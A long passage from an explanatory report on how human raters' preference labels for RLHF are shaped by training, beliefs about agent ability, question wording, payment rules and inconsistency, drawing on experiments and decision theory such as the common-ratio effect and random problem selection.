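Judging by the payments, training lengthened a session from about a quarter of an hour to about half an hour. In the spaceship game, the regret training did not change raters' labels. Those raters found it harder to focus than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale), and the researchers suspect fatigue.

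Teaching raters a model's assumptions doesn't help if the recordings can't determine the rewards. Partial-return training made the labels match the model better but gave worse rewards. Most recordings in that experiment lasted three steps. If the learner adds 2 to the reward for every step, each three-step recording gains 6 and no comparison between them changes. But a step with a reward of −1 now has a reward of +1, so the van does best by driving around forever without delivering anything. Recordings that end early at the destination rule this out. When the researchers added 50 such pairs with computer-generated labels, partial return produced near-optimal driving more often.

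The evidence is also weaker than the number of labels suggests. The significance tests count labels rather than raters, but most groups had only nine or ten raters, so one stubborn rater could supply a tenth of the data. In the question experiment, the researchers removed 33 of 60 people for poor understanding or inattention.

The training experiment removed 9 of 19 untrained raters but only 1 of 11 trained on regret, so regret training may have taught people the game as well as the rule. The regret-trained raters' labels also fitted partial return better than the untrained raters' labels did, as one would expect if they understood the game better. The result for partial-return training is more convincing because those raters' labels moved towards partial return and away from regret, which a better understanding of the game wouldn't explain.

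A further experiment is more relevant to risk because the van could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked ten raters which path reflected better decision-making, and the share of labels that matched regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. They asked another ten raters which path they would "prefer to start with", to draw attention to where the van ended up. That question significantly improved the fit to regret and had no significant effect on the fit to the model it was meant for. Developers should therefore test a question on a few raters before assuming that raters will understand it as its writer intended.

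### What raters believe the agent can do

The regret model assumes that an agent will behave perfectly after the recording stops. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace this assumption with whatever the rater expects:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (A₁ − A₂)))

A is how much better the recorded actions are than the agent's expected behaviour, assuming the agent then carries on as the rater expects. α measures how consistently the rater picks the better recording.

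Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road saves time worth 15, and a fall is worth −200. A rater who expects a fall 5% of the time and weights probabilities linearly values the cliff road at 15 − 0.05 × 200 = 5 and prefers it. If she treats 5% as 11%, as the loss curve implies, she values it at −7 and prefers the inland road. A second rater who weights probabilities linearly but thinks the car falls 11% of the time gives the same label. From the labels alone, a developer can't tell whether a rater overweights the risk or thinks the car is more likely to fall.

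Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should have in mind the best agent that training can produce, which may not be perfect. In a simplified setting with error-free labels, they prove that misjudging the value of one action by δ lowers the trained agent's performance by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 100 times δ, so the guarantee is weak.

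They also simulated agents that sometimes make a random move near a cliff.

| Share of random moves | Average result if the rater expects none | Average result if the rater expects the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs helped a little with clumsy agents, but at 10% the rater who expected perfection trained a better agent. Underrating a perfect agent did the most harm, cutting its result from 7.92 to 3.49 or less.

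To see whether beliefs affect real raters, the researchers recruited 259 people online and, after exclusions, compared three groups of 46. One group first watched a simulated car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a faster drive and a more careful one.

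People who had seen the crash chose the careful drives more often than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect size was 0.31, which means that if we draw one person from each group at random, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the experiment doesn't show what raters believe by default.

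The videos changed what people wrote about the car's abilities, but seeing a crash may also make accidents more vivid without changing anyone's estimate of how often they happen. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. A follow-up could ask raters to estimate the crash rate and check whether those estimates explain the shift in labels.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour from time to time during training. This conflicts with the regret training above, which taught raters to compare the "biggest possible final score" and so to assume perfect driving from then on. If an agent will keep making driving mistakes, raters should be taught to compare scores based on how it actually performs.

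### Whether training changes values or only labels

One objection to this kind of training is that if a developer teaches people a rule and their labels then follow it, the improved fit shows that they obeyed the rule, not that it describes what they want. The partial-return group received explicit instructions not to base their choice of path on whether the van might do better later, though untrained people do take this into account. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, they gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the regret group.

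Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to change a rater's values, only how the rater turns them into a preference. For example, a rater who follows the instruction to judge a decision and not its result can hate collisions as much as before, and the developer now knows what the label refers to. Raters' weak agreement with partial return is also consistent with this reply, since people could apply the rule without coming to believe in it.

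But their experiments can't show whether training distorts raters' values, because the researchers supplied those values by teaching raters what a delivery and a sheep were worth. Outside such experiments, raters have their own values, and separating those values from how raters express them is hardest for attitudes to risk. Teaching a rater to treat a 1% chance as 1% corrects a mistake if she misjudged the odds, but it overrides something she values if she accepts the odds and still wants protection against the worst case, as Buchak's theory allows.

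Asking raters whether they endorse their labels isn't enough to tell the two apart. *Aligning to Illusions* describes experiments in which people chose between photographs of faces and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained choices they had never made.

A better test would use people with real preferences, such as office workers who draft letters with an assistant every day. The researchers would teach one randomly chosen group to judge only the finished letter, teach another to judge how well the assistant handled the task, and leave a third untrained. All three groups would label the same recordings. The researchers would fit a reward model to each trained group's labels, using the rule that group had learned. Weeks later, everyone would choose an assistant for their own work, without instructions.

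If training changes only how people express their values, the groups' labels will differ, but the rewards fitted to them will match, and so will the assistants the groups later choose for themselves. If the groups choose different assistants, training has changed what they want. If they choose the same assistants but the fitted rewards differ, at least one labelling rule has led raters to misreport their values. The same test would work for probabilities if one group learned to weight them linearly and everyone later chose between a steady assistant and an erratic one.

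### Wording a question about risk

Developers can describe a risk to raters as a percentage or a frequency. "10 of every 1,000 runs" is easier to picture than "1%", but frequencies don't prevent framing effects, which McNeil's participants showed when they read counts out of 100. People can also react to the size of the count and neglect the total. In a 1997 study by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a cancer as riskier when they were told it killed 1,286 of 10,000 people than when they were told it killed 24.14 of 100. All options should therefore use the same total, with the percentage alongside.

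The total used to state a risk can also affect whose point of view a rater takes. A rater who reads "10,000 failures in a million uses" may think like the developer, who can be nearly certain of the number of failures, while one who reads "a 1 in 100 chance that it fails for you" may think like a single user. The instructions should use the wording that matches the decision the labels will support.

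Each description should state both the successes and the failures, such as "In 1,000 runs, this agent finishes 990 without damage and deletes a file in 10." Every rater then has the same information, though some may still dwell on the failures. The developer can show half the raters the failures first. If the two halves give clearly different labels, the developer has measured a framing effect and should report it, even if they average the labels.

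If the labels will be used to decide whether to replace an existing agent, it makes sense to give every rater the same reference point, such as "the current agent deletes a file in 20 of 1,000 runs". The labels then describe upgrades from that agent, and may not apply once it has been replaced. For a general reward scale, it is better to remove the reference point by calling the options A and B and not saying which one users already have.

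The order of the questions, and of the two options on the screen, should be randomised separately for each rater. Correcting for order while training the reward model is no substitute. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used every label twice, the second time with the two recordings swapped, which stops a reward model from learning that the first recording is usually better. But if a rater chose a recording only because it came first, both copies of the label contain that error.

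## Paying raters without distorting their answers

Pay affects how carefully raters judge and sometimes which answer they give. A flat rate gives them no reason to lie, but also none to read closely. Paying for one randomly drawn answer rewards care, and in theory raters will still compare finished outputs honestly even if they weight probabilities. The method is less reliable for lottery questions. In *Validated RIS*, Calford and Chakraborty (2025) tested it on 1,003 people. It changed the answers to two of four questions, apparently in large part because people put little effort into a question that probably wouldn't count.

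### How pay comes to depend on answers

Little is public about how developers pay raters. Lambert estimates that each comparison costs the developer a dollar or more, but this doesn't show how much the rater receives or whether the amount depends on the answers. Economists haven't settled on one method of paying participants in their own experiments. Healy (2026), in *The Theory of Incentive Compatible Experiments*, counts 59 experiments in leading journals as of 2011. Of the 32 with more than one task, 18 paid for every task and 8 paid for one chosen at random.

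The simplest arrangement is a flat fee per hour or per label. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that forming a careful opinion takes effort, but raters on a flat fee earn the same without it. Developers who want to reward effort can tie pay to the answers in three ways.

- Check questions are items with a known right answer, mixed in with the rest. Raters who pass get a bonus or more work.
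- Agreement bonuses go to raters whose answers match other raters' answers.
- Consequential choices give raters what they chose, such as a month's use of the assistant they preferred or the winnings from the lottery they picked.

Check questions work when one answer is plainly broken, for example because it stops mid-sentence. Raters don't know which items are checks, so they have a reason to read all of them. But when the choice between two poems is a matter of taste, a check question only tests whether the rater agrees with the developer, and raters who want the bonus will learn to answer as the developer would.

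Consequential choices, in which raters receive the option they pick, suit comparisons between whole assistants or between lotteries over money. They don't suit most text labels. A rater who has compared two summaries has already read both, so receiving the one she chose is no reward.

### Paying for one answer drawn at random

If a rater makes 50 choices and gets everything she chose, her later choices depend on what she already has. Healy quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a man on a hot day likes a swim best, then a shower, then a beer. Once he is sure of the swim, he is choosing whether to add a shower or a beer to it. He may well take the beer, although he would prefer the shower if he could have only one of the two and no swim.

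Gambles have the same problem. A newsletter from Ohio State University gives the example of someone who hates risk but picks a risky stock over a safe treasury bill every time, because many stocks together aren't very risky. A rater who will be paid for the outcomes of 50 gambles will seem more willing to take risks than she would be if she faced only one of them.

Random problem selection avoids this by paying for only one answer. The rater makes all 50 choices, the developer draws one question at random, and the rater gets what she chose in it. Suppose there are three questions, and the rater prefers C to D in the second. If the developer draws that question, she gets C only if she chose it.

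| | Question 1 drawn | Question 2 drawn | Question 3 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | A | C | E |
| One false answer | A | D | E |

A false answer to question 2 leaves the rater worse off if the developer draws that question and makes no difference otherwise. She will therefore tell the truth if she satisfies monotonicity, meaning that she never chooses a set of answers when another set is at least as good in every draw and better in at least one.

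Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, prove a stronger result. If we assume only that people's preferences satisfy monotonicity, random problem selection is essentially the only incentive compatible payment rule, meaning the only one under which truthful answers always serve the rater best. The exceptions are small variations in which the developer pays a fixed sum in some draws, or pays for a question that nobody asked but that the other answers settle. For example, if a rater prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the developer knows that she would pick A from all three. Paying for every answer is incentive compatible under a different condition, that the favourites from each question also make the best bundle, which may not hold for the man on the hot day.

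Rules of this kind can't elicit truthful answers to some requests. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, studies shortlists of acceptable options. A developer can reward raters for truthfully naming their favourite acceptable answer or every acceptable answer. But if the developer shows five answers and wants only the best two acceptable ones, no such rule can elicit exactly that list.

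### Raters who work out the overall odds

Monotonicity and reduction are both reasonable habits, but a rater who violates the independence axiom cannot have both. Reduction means treating a two-stage lottery as a single one, so that a one-in-four draw followed by an 80% chance of $7 counts as a 20% chance of $7. Brown and Healy give a short proof in *Separated Decisions* that anyone who satisfies both monotonicity and reduction also satisfies independence.

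Suppose a rater prefers A to B, and the developer may draw a different question for payment, in which she chose C. By monotonicity, she would rather report A than B. By reduction, reporting A gives her a mixture of A and C, and reporting B gives her a mixture of B and C with the same probabilities. She therefore prefers the mixture containing A, whatever C is, which is the independence axiom. So a rater who violates independence either doesn't reduce or sometimes has a reason to lie.

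The common-ratio problem shows how a rater can come to misreport her preference. Suppose she prefers a sure $5 to an 80% chance of $7, but prefers a 20% chance of $7 to a 25% chance of $5. The developer asks her the first question and tells her that it has a one-in-four chance of counting, and that she gets nothing if it doesn't count. If she multiplies the probabilities together, she compares a 25% chance of $5 with a 20% chance of $7, and reports that she prefers the $7 gamble. She would have taken the $5 if the question had been certain to count. Paying only some participants creates the same situation. *Paying none, some or all?* examines a version in which each person has only some chance of being selected, and those selected receive the outcome of one choice.

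A rater can have a reason to lie even if every question pays something. In an example from Healy, a lottery L gives an even chance of $3 or nothing. One question offers a choice between L and $1, the other offers a choice between L and $2, and each has a 50% chance of counting. A rater with Tversky and Kahneman's median weighting and value curves values L at about $1.12, so her truthful answers are L to the first question and $2 to the second.

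| Answers | Overall lottery if she reduces | Sure amount it is worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| L and $2 (truthful) | 25% chance of $3, 50% of $2, 25% of nothing | $1.32 |
| $1 and $2 | 50% chance of $2, 50% of $1 | $1.41 |

She does better by pretending to prefer $1 to L, because this removes the chance of getting nothing.

Asking raters for prices doesn't avoid the problem. In the standard pricing mechanism, the rater states what a lottery is worth to her, and the developer then draws a price at random. If the price is at least as high as the value she stated, she gets the price in money; otherwise she gets the lottery. Karni and Safra (1987) prove in *"Preference Reversal" and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods* that this mechanism reveals her certainty equivalents if and only if her preferences are linear in probabilities.

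Suppose a rater is asked to state her price for an 80% chance of $10, and a random price is drawn evenly between $0 and $10. If she values money linearly and weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's curve, the lottery is worth $6.07 to her. But if she also combines the chances from the price draw and the lottery into one set of overall probabilities before weighting them, which is called reduction, she does best to state about $7.34. Healy notes that Karni and Safra assumed reduction without saying so, and that many economists then wrongly concluded that random problem selection works only for people who maximise expected utility. A rater who weights probabilities can still answer truthfully if she treats each question as if it were the only one.

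For most preference labels, it doesn't matter whether raters reduce compound lotteries. If a rater chooses between finished items whose value she knows, a false answer only moves some probability from a better item to a worse one. A rater with rank-dependent utility never prefers such a change, so she answers truthfully even if she reduces. Reduction can distort her answers when the options are themselves lotteries, such as two tax answers when she has to use the one she picks and isn't sure it is right.

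### Lists and separate screens

In Brown and Healy's experiment, described in the section on lottery questions, the payment rule changed people's answers when the questions appeared in a list but not when they appeared on separate screens. Students at Ohio State University chose 20 times between a safe lottery, with an even chance of $10 or $5, and a risky one that paid $15 or nothing. The chance of $15 rose from 5% in the first choice to 100% in the last.

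When the choices appeared in a list, random problem selection made students 18 percentage points less likely to take the risk in choice 14 (p = 0.041), so they looked more cautious than they were. When the choices appeared on separate screens in random order, the difference was 3 points in the other direction and not statistically significant (p = 0.697). Brown and Healy suspect that a list looks like one decision about where to switch, which encourages people to reduce the choices and the random selection to a single lottery, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

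This comparison isolates the payment rule better than many earlier ones because all these students saw the same questions, whether any choice could count or only the fourteenth. Another 61 students saw only choice 14, and 55.7% of them took the risk, close to the 51.7% among students who saw the whole list when any choice could count. The list seems to have made students bolder while the payment rule made them more cautious, and the two effects nearly cancelled. A researcher who compared only those two groups would therefore have wrongly concluded that the payment rule did not distort answers.

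The experiment had only about 60 students per group, so its evidence is weak. The estimate for separate screens has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable distortion. The two formats' effects differ by about 22 points, which is only 1.7 standard errors. Earlier studies give some support. Brown and Healy count nine comparisons, including their own, in which everyone saw the same questions. Two of the three that used lists found a distortion, and none of the six that separated the questions did. Healy (2026), in *Empirical Tests of Incentive Compatibility*, adds that nobody has tested whether the separate screens or the random order accounts for the difference.

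Separate screens may also make people careless. In the last choice, the risky option paid $15 for certain and the safe one paid at most $10. Nobody who saw the choices in a list picked the safe option there, but 4 of the 61 students who saw them on separate screens did.

### When a question probably won't count

Calford and Chakraborty also showed their questions one at a time and still found distortion. Their 1,003 online participants first answered 24 questions, knowing that either one of these or a later question would determine their pay. They then learned which part counted and answered one of the earlier questions again. For about half of them, only this repeated answer determined their pay, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers under both payment rules. A separate control group of 490 people answered only one question each.

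Two of the four test questions were the common-ratio pair. The third was a two-stage version of the pair's second question, in which people picked one of the first question's options, then had a one-in-four chance of getting it and otherwise got nothing. In the fourth, participants earned $6 for correctly saying which of two pictures had more black dots, and $1 otherwise. The table shows the share who took the safer option or, for the dots, answered correctly.

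| Question | One of many may count | Only this one counts | Doesn't count | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for sure or 80% chance of $7 | 82% | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| The same choice after a one-in-four draw | 74% | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| 25% chance of $5 or 20% chance of $7 | 54% | 75% | 45% | 64% |
| Which picture has more dots | 61% | 84% | 49% | 79% |

Random problem selection significantly changed the answers to the last two questions. It also distorted the relationship between answers in five of the six pairs of questions, which matters when checking whether raters are consistent. Based on the 24 questions alone, 59% of participants followed the independence axiom in the common-ratio pair. Using instead the answers people gave to the second question when only that one counted, Calford and Chakraborty found that 69% did (95% confidence interval 61% to 77%).

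The usual common-ratio pattern also shrank. Before the correction, the share who took the safer option was 26 percentage points higher in the first question than in the second, and afterwards it was 12 points higher. People still violated independence in the expected direction, but about half of the effect seems to have come from how the researchers paid them.

Reduction doesn't explain these results well. It should distort answers to the first question most, because a sure $5 is no longer sure when the question may not count, but those answers hardly changed. Attitudes to risk shouldn't matter for the dots question, since everyone earns more by picking the right picture, but people spent a median of 20 seconds on it when it was one of many questions that might count and 57 seconds when it was the only one that counted.

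Inattention fits the results better. On both distorted questions, unpaid answers were close to a coin flip, and answers under random problem selection were about two thirds of the way from the fully paid answers to the unpaid ones. At the start, each of the 24 questions had a 1 in 48 chance of determining payment. The extra $5 for a correct dot count was therefore worth about 10 cents on average, which is little reward for close to a minute of counting.

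Some participants may have treated their answers as one combined gamble, so inattention may not be the whole explanation. People whose choices in a different set of lotteries fitted monotonicity were 11 to 14 percentage points more likely to give the same answer under both payment rules. A similar measure unrelated to monotonicity did not predict who would do so.

The size of the distortion also depends on the benchmark. On the 25% question, answers under random problem selection differ by 21 points from the fully paid repeats but by only 10 from the control group. On the two-stage question, which Calford and Chakraborty count as undistorted, they differ from the control group by 14 points, about three standard errors. The control group hadn't seen any other questions, so the differences from it may partly reflect what the other participants learned from earlier questions.

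Calford and Chakraborty's results show that separating the questions isn't enough to prevent distortion. Brown and Healy's results don't contradict this, because their groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect and they asked about different lotteries. A developer can run the same check by repeating one question at the end of a session and telling a random half of the raters that only this answer counts for the prize. If those raters' answers differ from their earlier ones, the prize is probably too small or spread over too many questions.

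### Raters who steer the next question

Labelling software can save time by choosing each question based on the previous answers, but this gives paid raters a new reason to lie. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) describes an experimenter who keeps raising a sure amount until the respondent prefers it to a lottery, and then pays out the respondent's choice from one of the questions asked.

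Suppose the lottery is an even chance of $10 or nothing, and the sure amount starts at $1 and rises by $1 each time. A rater who values the lottery at its average of $5 would truthfully accept the sure amount at $5 and earn $5 on average. If she holds out until the offer reaches $10, nine of the ten questions pay the lottery and one pays $10, so she earns $5.50 on average and the developer wrongly concludes that she loves risk.

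The tradeoff method from the section on lottery questions is even more vulnerable to strategic answers, because each answer becomes one of the prizes in the next question. In the law firm example, a rater who says 40 minutes instead of 25 is offered a better version A in the next question.

Echenique and Prasad show that the experimenter can sometimes infer the true answer from the inflated one, but in their example this works only if the rater maximises expected utility and the shape of their utility curve is known. They also design a payment rule for certainty equivalents that depends only on the final decision, so the experimenter can halve the range of possible values with each question. But paying only for the last question can make lying more attractive, as in another of their examples, where a false first answer leads to a more generous second question.

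Healy suggests paying the rater as if she had answered a fixed list of questions. The developer writes down every possible question in advance, draws one, and uses the rater's answers to work out what she would have chosen. In the example with the sure amounts, the draw could be any offer from $1 to $10, however early she stopped. If she pretends to switch at $10 instead of $5, she gets the lottery when the draw is $6, $7, $8 or $9, even though she would prefer the money. This removes her incentive to lie, provided she treats each question separately.

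Raters can influence which questions they get only if they understand how their answers determine the next question. Flat pay removes the financial reason to do this, but raters may still do it to save time. If choosing "much better" opens a box for an explanation, raters who want to finish sooner will learn to choose "slightly better".

### Bonuses for agreeing with other raters

Agreement bonuses are attractive because they don't require a right answer. Lehmann traces them to a 2004 computer game by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, in which two players labelled the same image and earned points if their labels matched. But players do best by guessing what others will say. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because few players will know the exact species.

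Paying raters to agree with each other can discourage them from reporting errors that others miss. Suppose the better written of two medical answers gives a wrong dose, and a rater expects 70% of the other raters to overlook the error and choose that answer. If she gets a dollar for matching another rater, she has a 30% chance of earning it by answering honestly and a 70% chance by choosing the dangerous answer. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, because everyone prefers a higher chance of the same dollar. Agreement between raters goes up while the labels become less informative, so the developer can no longer use agreement as a sign of quality.

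Lehmann reviews over 25 payment rules for answers that nobody can verify. Under many of them, answering honestly is the best strategy as long as everyone else does the same, but Lehmann finds the evidence that they work "sparse and weak" and doesn't yet recommend using them. Most of the rules are too complicated to explain to respondents, and raters who talk to each other can cheat by coordinating their answers.

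One of the more promising tests randomly assigned 1,284 people to one of three payment rules. People rewarded for predicting the forecasts of others with strong track records gave more accurate answers than people who were not rewarded for accuracy. But this rule depends on having a good stand-in for the truth, which skilled forecasters' estimates provide, and there is none for which poem a rater likes better.

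The theory behind such payments also tends to assume risk neutrality. Even when the truth will come out, Lehmann notes, standard scoring rules guarantee honesty only if respondents care about nothing but their average pay. This affects the fact-checkers in an earlier section, who estimate the chance that an answer is right. Suppose a fact-checker states a chance q and the developer pays

1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the answer is right, and 1 − q² dollars if it is wrong

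A risk-neutral fact-checker who is 80% sure an answer is right earns the most on average by saying 80%. A fact-checker who weights probabilities with Tversky and Kahneman's curve does best by saying 61% when he is 80% sure, and 50% when he is 60% sure. The payment rule pushes his estimates towards 50%, so the developer will underrate answers that are probably right.

### Choosing a payment rule

A developer can correct this by paying in chances of winning one fixed prize. Instead of 96 cents, the fact-checker gets a 96% chance of $20. The only outcomes are now the prize or nothing, so a higher overall chance is better whatever his utility or weighting curve. He does best by reporting 80% when he is 80% sure.

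This works only if the rater reduces, meaning that he combines his uncertainty about the answer with the later draw for the prize into a single probability. Random problem selection requires that raters not reduce when the questions are about lotteries, because a rater who weights probabilities may then answer untruthfully. Some people reduce and others don't. After their correction, Calford and Chakraborty found that 63% of participants made the same choice in the two-stage and one-stage versions of a question, and random errors explain some of the differing choices.

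| Payment | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | Opinions about finished answers | Careless reading |
| Flat pay with check questions | The same, if some answers are plainly broken | Raters copy the developer's taste |
| One randomly drawn answer | Choices whose results raters will receive | Little effort if many questions share one prize, and lies about lotteries |
| Chance of a fixed prize | Estimates that the developer can verify | Raters who don't combine the two stages, or don't understand the rule |
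| Agreement bonus | Facts that most raters can see | Guessing the majority |

Flat pay is the best default for ordinary text comparisons, at a rate high enough to give raters time to read. Developers can add check questions if these have objectively right answers. Raters who are unsure should still be able to say so, because penalising ties would lead them to guess.

Random problem selection is worth the effort for the few dozen lottery questions that set a reward scale, if the outcomes are money or something else the developer can give raters. The questions should appear one at a time in random order, and each prize should appear in only a few of them.

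The safest method is to ask each rater a single question that is certain to count, but it is expensive. Calford and Chakraborty paid their control group about $5.30 per person for one answer, and their main group about $8 per person for 25 answers, or 32 cents each. Because the single-question method costs roughly sixteen times as much per answer, it makes sense to keep it for checking a few of the anchors.

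## Testing whether the labels are stable

Developers can check their labels by asking raters some questions twice. If a rater prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday, at least one of the labels doesn't reflect a settled preference. Repeated questions show how much of a dataset is random, and so how accurate a reward model trained on it can be. They don't show why an answer changed, and random error alone can produce some of the patterns that psychologists treat as violations of expected utility.

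### Five ways to ask twice

1. Repeat a comparison later, with enough other work in between that the rater won't remember it. A changed answer may be a slip, a change of mind or a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly over time. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the rater has a preference either, because someone who always picks the longer response will never change.

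2. Reword the instructions or the prompt without changing the meaning. If the answer changes, the rater may have a constructed preference, which is a judgement that people assemble on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The test can't show which wording gets closer to what the rater wants, and it relies on the developer to judge that the two wordings mean the same.

3. Swap the two answers on the screen. A rater who picks the left-hand answer both times was probably influenced by its position, or used the first answer as a reference point. The developer still doesn't know which answer the rater would prefer without that influence.

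4. Ask related questions, such as several pairs in which one answer is blunt and the other tactful. Choices without any pattern suggest that the rater has no settled view of bluntness. But a rater may have good reasons to want it in a code review and not in a letter of condolence.

5. Close a circle by having the rater compare A with B, B with C, and C with A at different times. If the choices run in a circle, no single reward scale fits them, but slips often cause circles too.

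None of these tests shows whether raters understand the question in the same way. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean comforting can both pass all five. For this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews, or statistical comparisons of how different groups answer the same items.

The second and third tests also need exact repeats as a baseline. Suppose raters agree with themselves 80% of the time when they see the same pair in the same order, and 70% when the order changes. Changing the order adds ten points of disagreement to the twenty that occur anyway. A developer who ran only the swapped version would wrongly attribute all thirty points to the order.

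### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. The researchers used a language model to find similar texts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points.

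| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The 15-point threshold is about one standard deviation of the changes in a rater's scores. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 32% of them will exceed it, so the threshold can't separate ordinary error from the absence of a preference, although Ghafouri and colleagues consider a difference of this size too large to be ordinary noise.

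Similar texts can also deserve different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 71 did not contain identical responses, so the raters may have had good reason to score them differently. In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, which supply 392 of the observations, the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher harm score, for example because it asked how to win the trust of children under 12 and the other asked about teenagers.

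The other three pairs are more informative because their prompts make the same request in different words. Here 29.2% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so it isn't clear how much of the variation comes from the wording and how much from random error.

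PRISM contains exact repeats, in which a rater scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases where these scores were at least 15 points apart. They read each case and sorted it into one of four types.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
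| Measurement artefact, such as careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores disagreed, so 25 out of 44 is the share of non-attitudes among large disagreements. They acknowledge that they can't estimate the share among all labels. They also report that all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar small talk were non-attitudes. This follows almost directly from their method, because they classified a case as a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of a preference that someone might have about it. A rater who moved the slider carelessly could have produced the same three scores for "Hello". The category is still useful in practice, because if an exchange gives people nothing to prefer,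 better instructions won't help and the developer should leave it out.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters were also more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The abstract describes the 13-point gap between the halves as the effect of filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

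To interpret the 18.6%, we need to know how many verdicts would change if the developer removed raters at random. If 55 of 100 people call a prompt harmful and 50 leave at random, the majority reverses about 12% of the time. Leniency and inconsistency may also be linked by how raters use the scale. A rater who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while one who uses the whole scale has more room to vary. Filtering for consistency could therefore remove the raters who make the finest distinctions.

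Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey of 15 participants, two of whom (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores to reworded prompts. The researchers did not train a reward model on filtered labels, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering would improve one.

Defenders of current practice can reply that richer statistical models could account for all of this inconsistency. A Bradley-Terry model with a consistency parameter for each rater would discount people who answer at random, and a separate harshness term would correct for lenient raters. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that developers should treat the four types differently. They would exclude non-attitudes, redesign questions that produce constructed preferences and repair tasks that confuse people. They are right that no parameter can repair a confusing task. Their other argument,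 that standard noise models can't handle inconsistency that leans towards leniency, is weaker because a harshness term is easy to add. But the richer models also need repeated questions, because one label per pair provides little evidence for distinguishing a rater with unusual tastes from one who is guessing.

### When random error looks like a violation of expected utility

A rater who follows expected utility without error makes the same choice in both pairs of the common-ratio problem. If the rater instead makes errors of the kind Bradley-Terry assumes, the chance of taking the safer option is a logistic function of the gap in expected utility. Both probabilities in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so the gap is a quarter as large and errors are more likely.

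| Choice | Gap in expected utility | Chance of taking the safer option |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $5 or 80% chance of $7 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 25% chance of $5 or 20% chance of $7 | 0.3 | 57% |

If the errors are independent, 33% of such people switch from the safer option to the riskier one and 13% switch the other way. This looks like the usual violation of the independence axiom, although everyone in the example has expected-utility preferences.

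The money managers' choices in the first section are harder to explain this way. The gap in expected utility is the same in both of their problems, so errors of this kind are equally likely in each.

Whether noise can imitate the common-ratio effect depends on what the noise affects. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, consider people whose utility for money fluctuates between choices but who always maximise expected utility. Dividing the probabilities of winning by four doesn't change how often these people choose each option, so any difference between the two choice rates is evidence against expected utility.

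Because nobody knows which kind of noise people have, Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter test that counts a common-ratio effect only if most people choose the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. Errors that are equally likely to favour either option cannot produce this reversal, because they can pull a choice rate towards 50% but not past it.

In *How Common Is the Common-Ratio Effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2023) collected 143 experimental designs and found the effect in 59.4% of them. Under the stricter test, they found the effect in 41% and the reverse effect in 7%. In Calford and Chakraborty's study of payment rules, most people chose the safer option in both common-ratio questions, so the pair fails this test. Random error could therefore explain the effect that remained after Calford and Chakraborty corrected for the payment rule.

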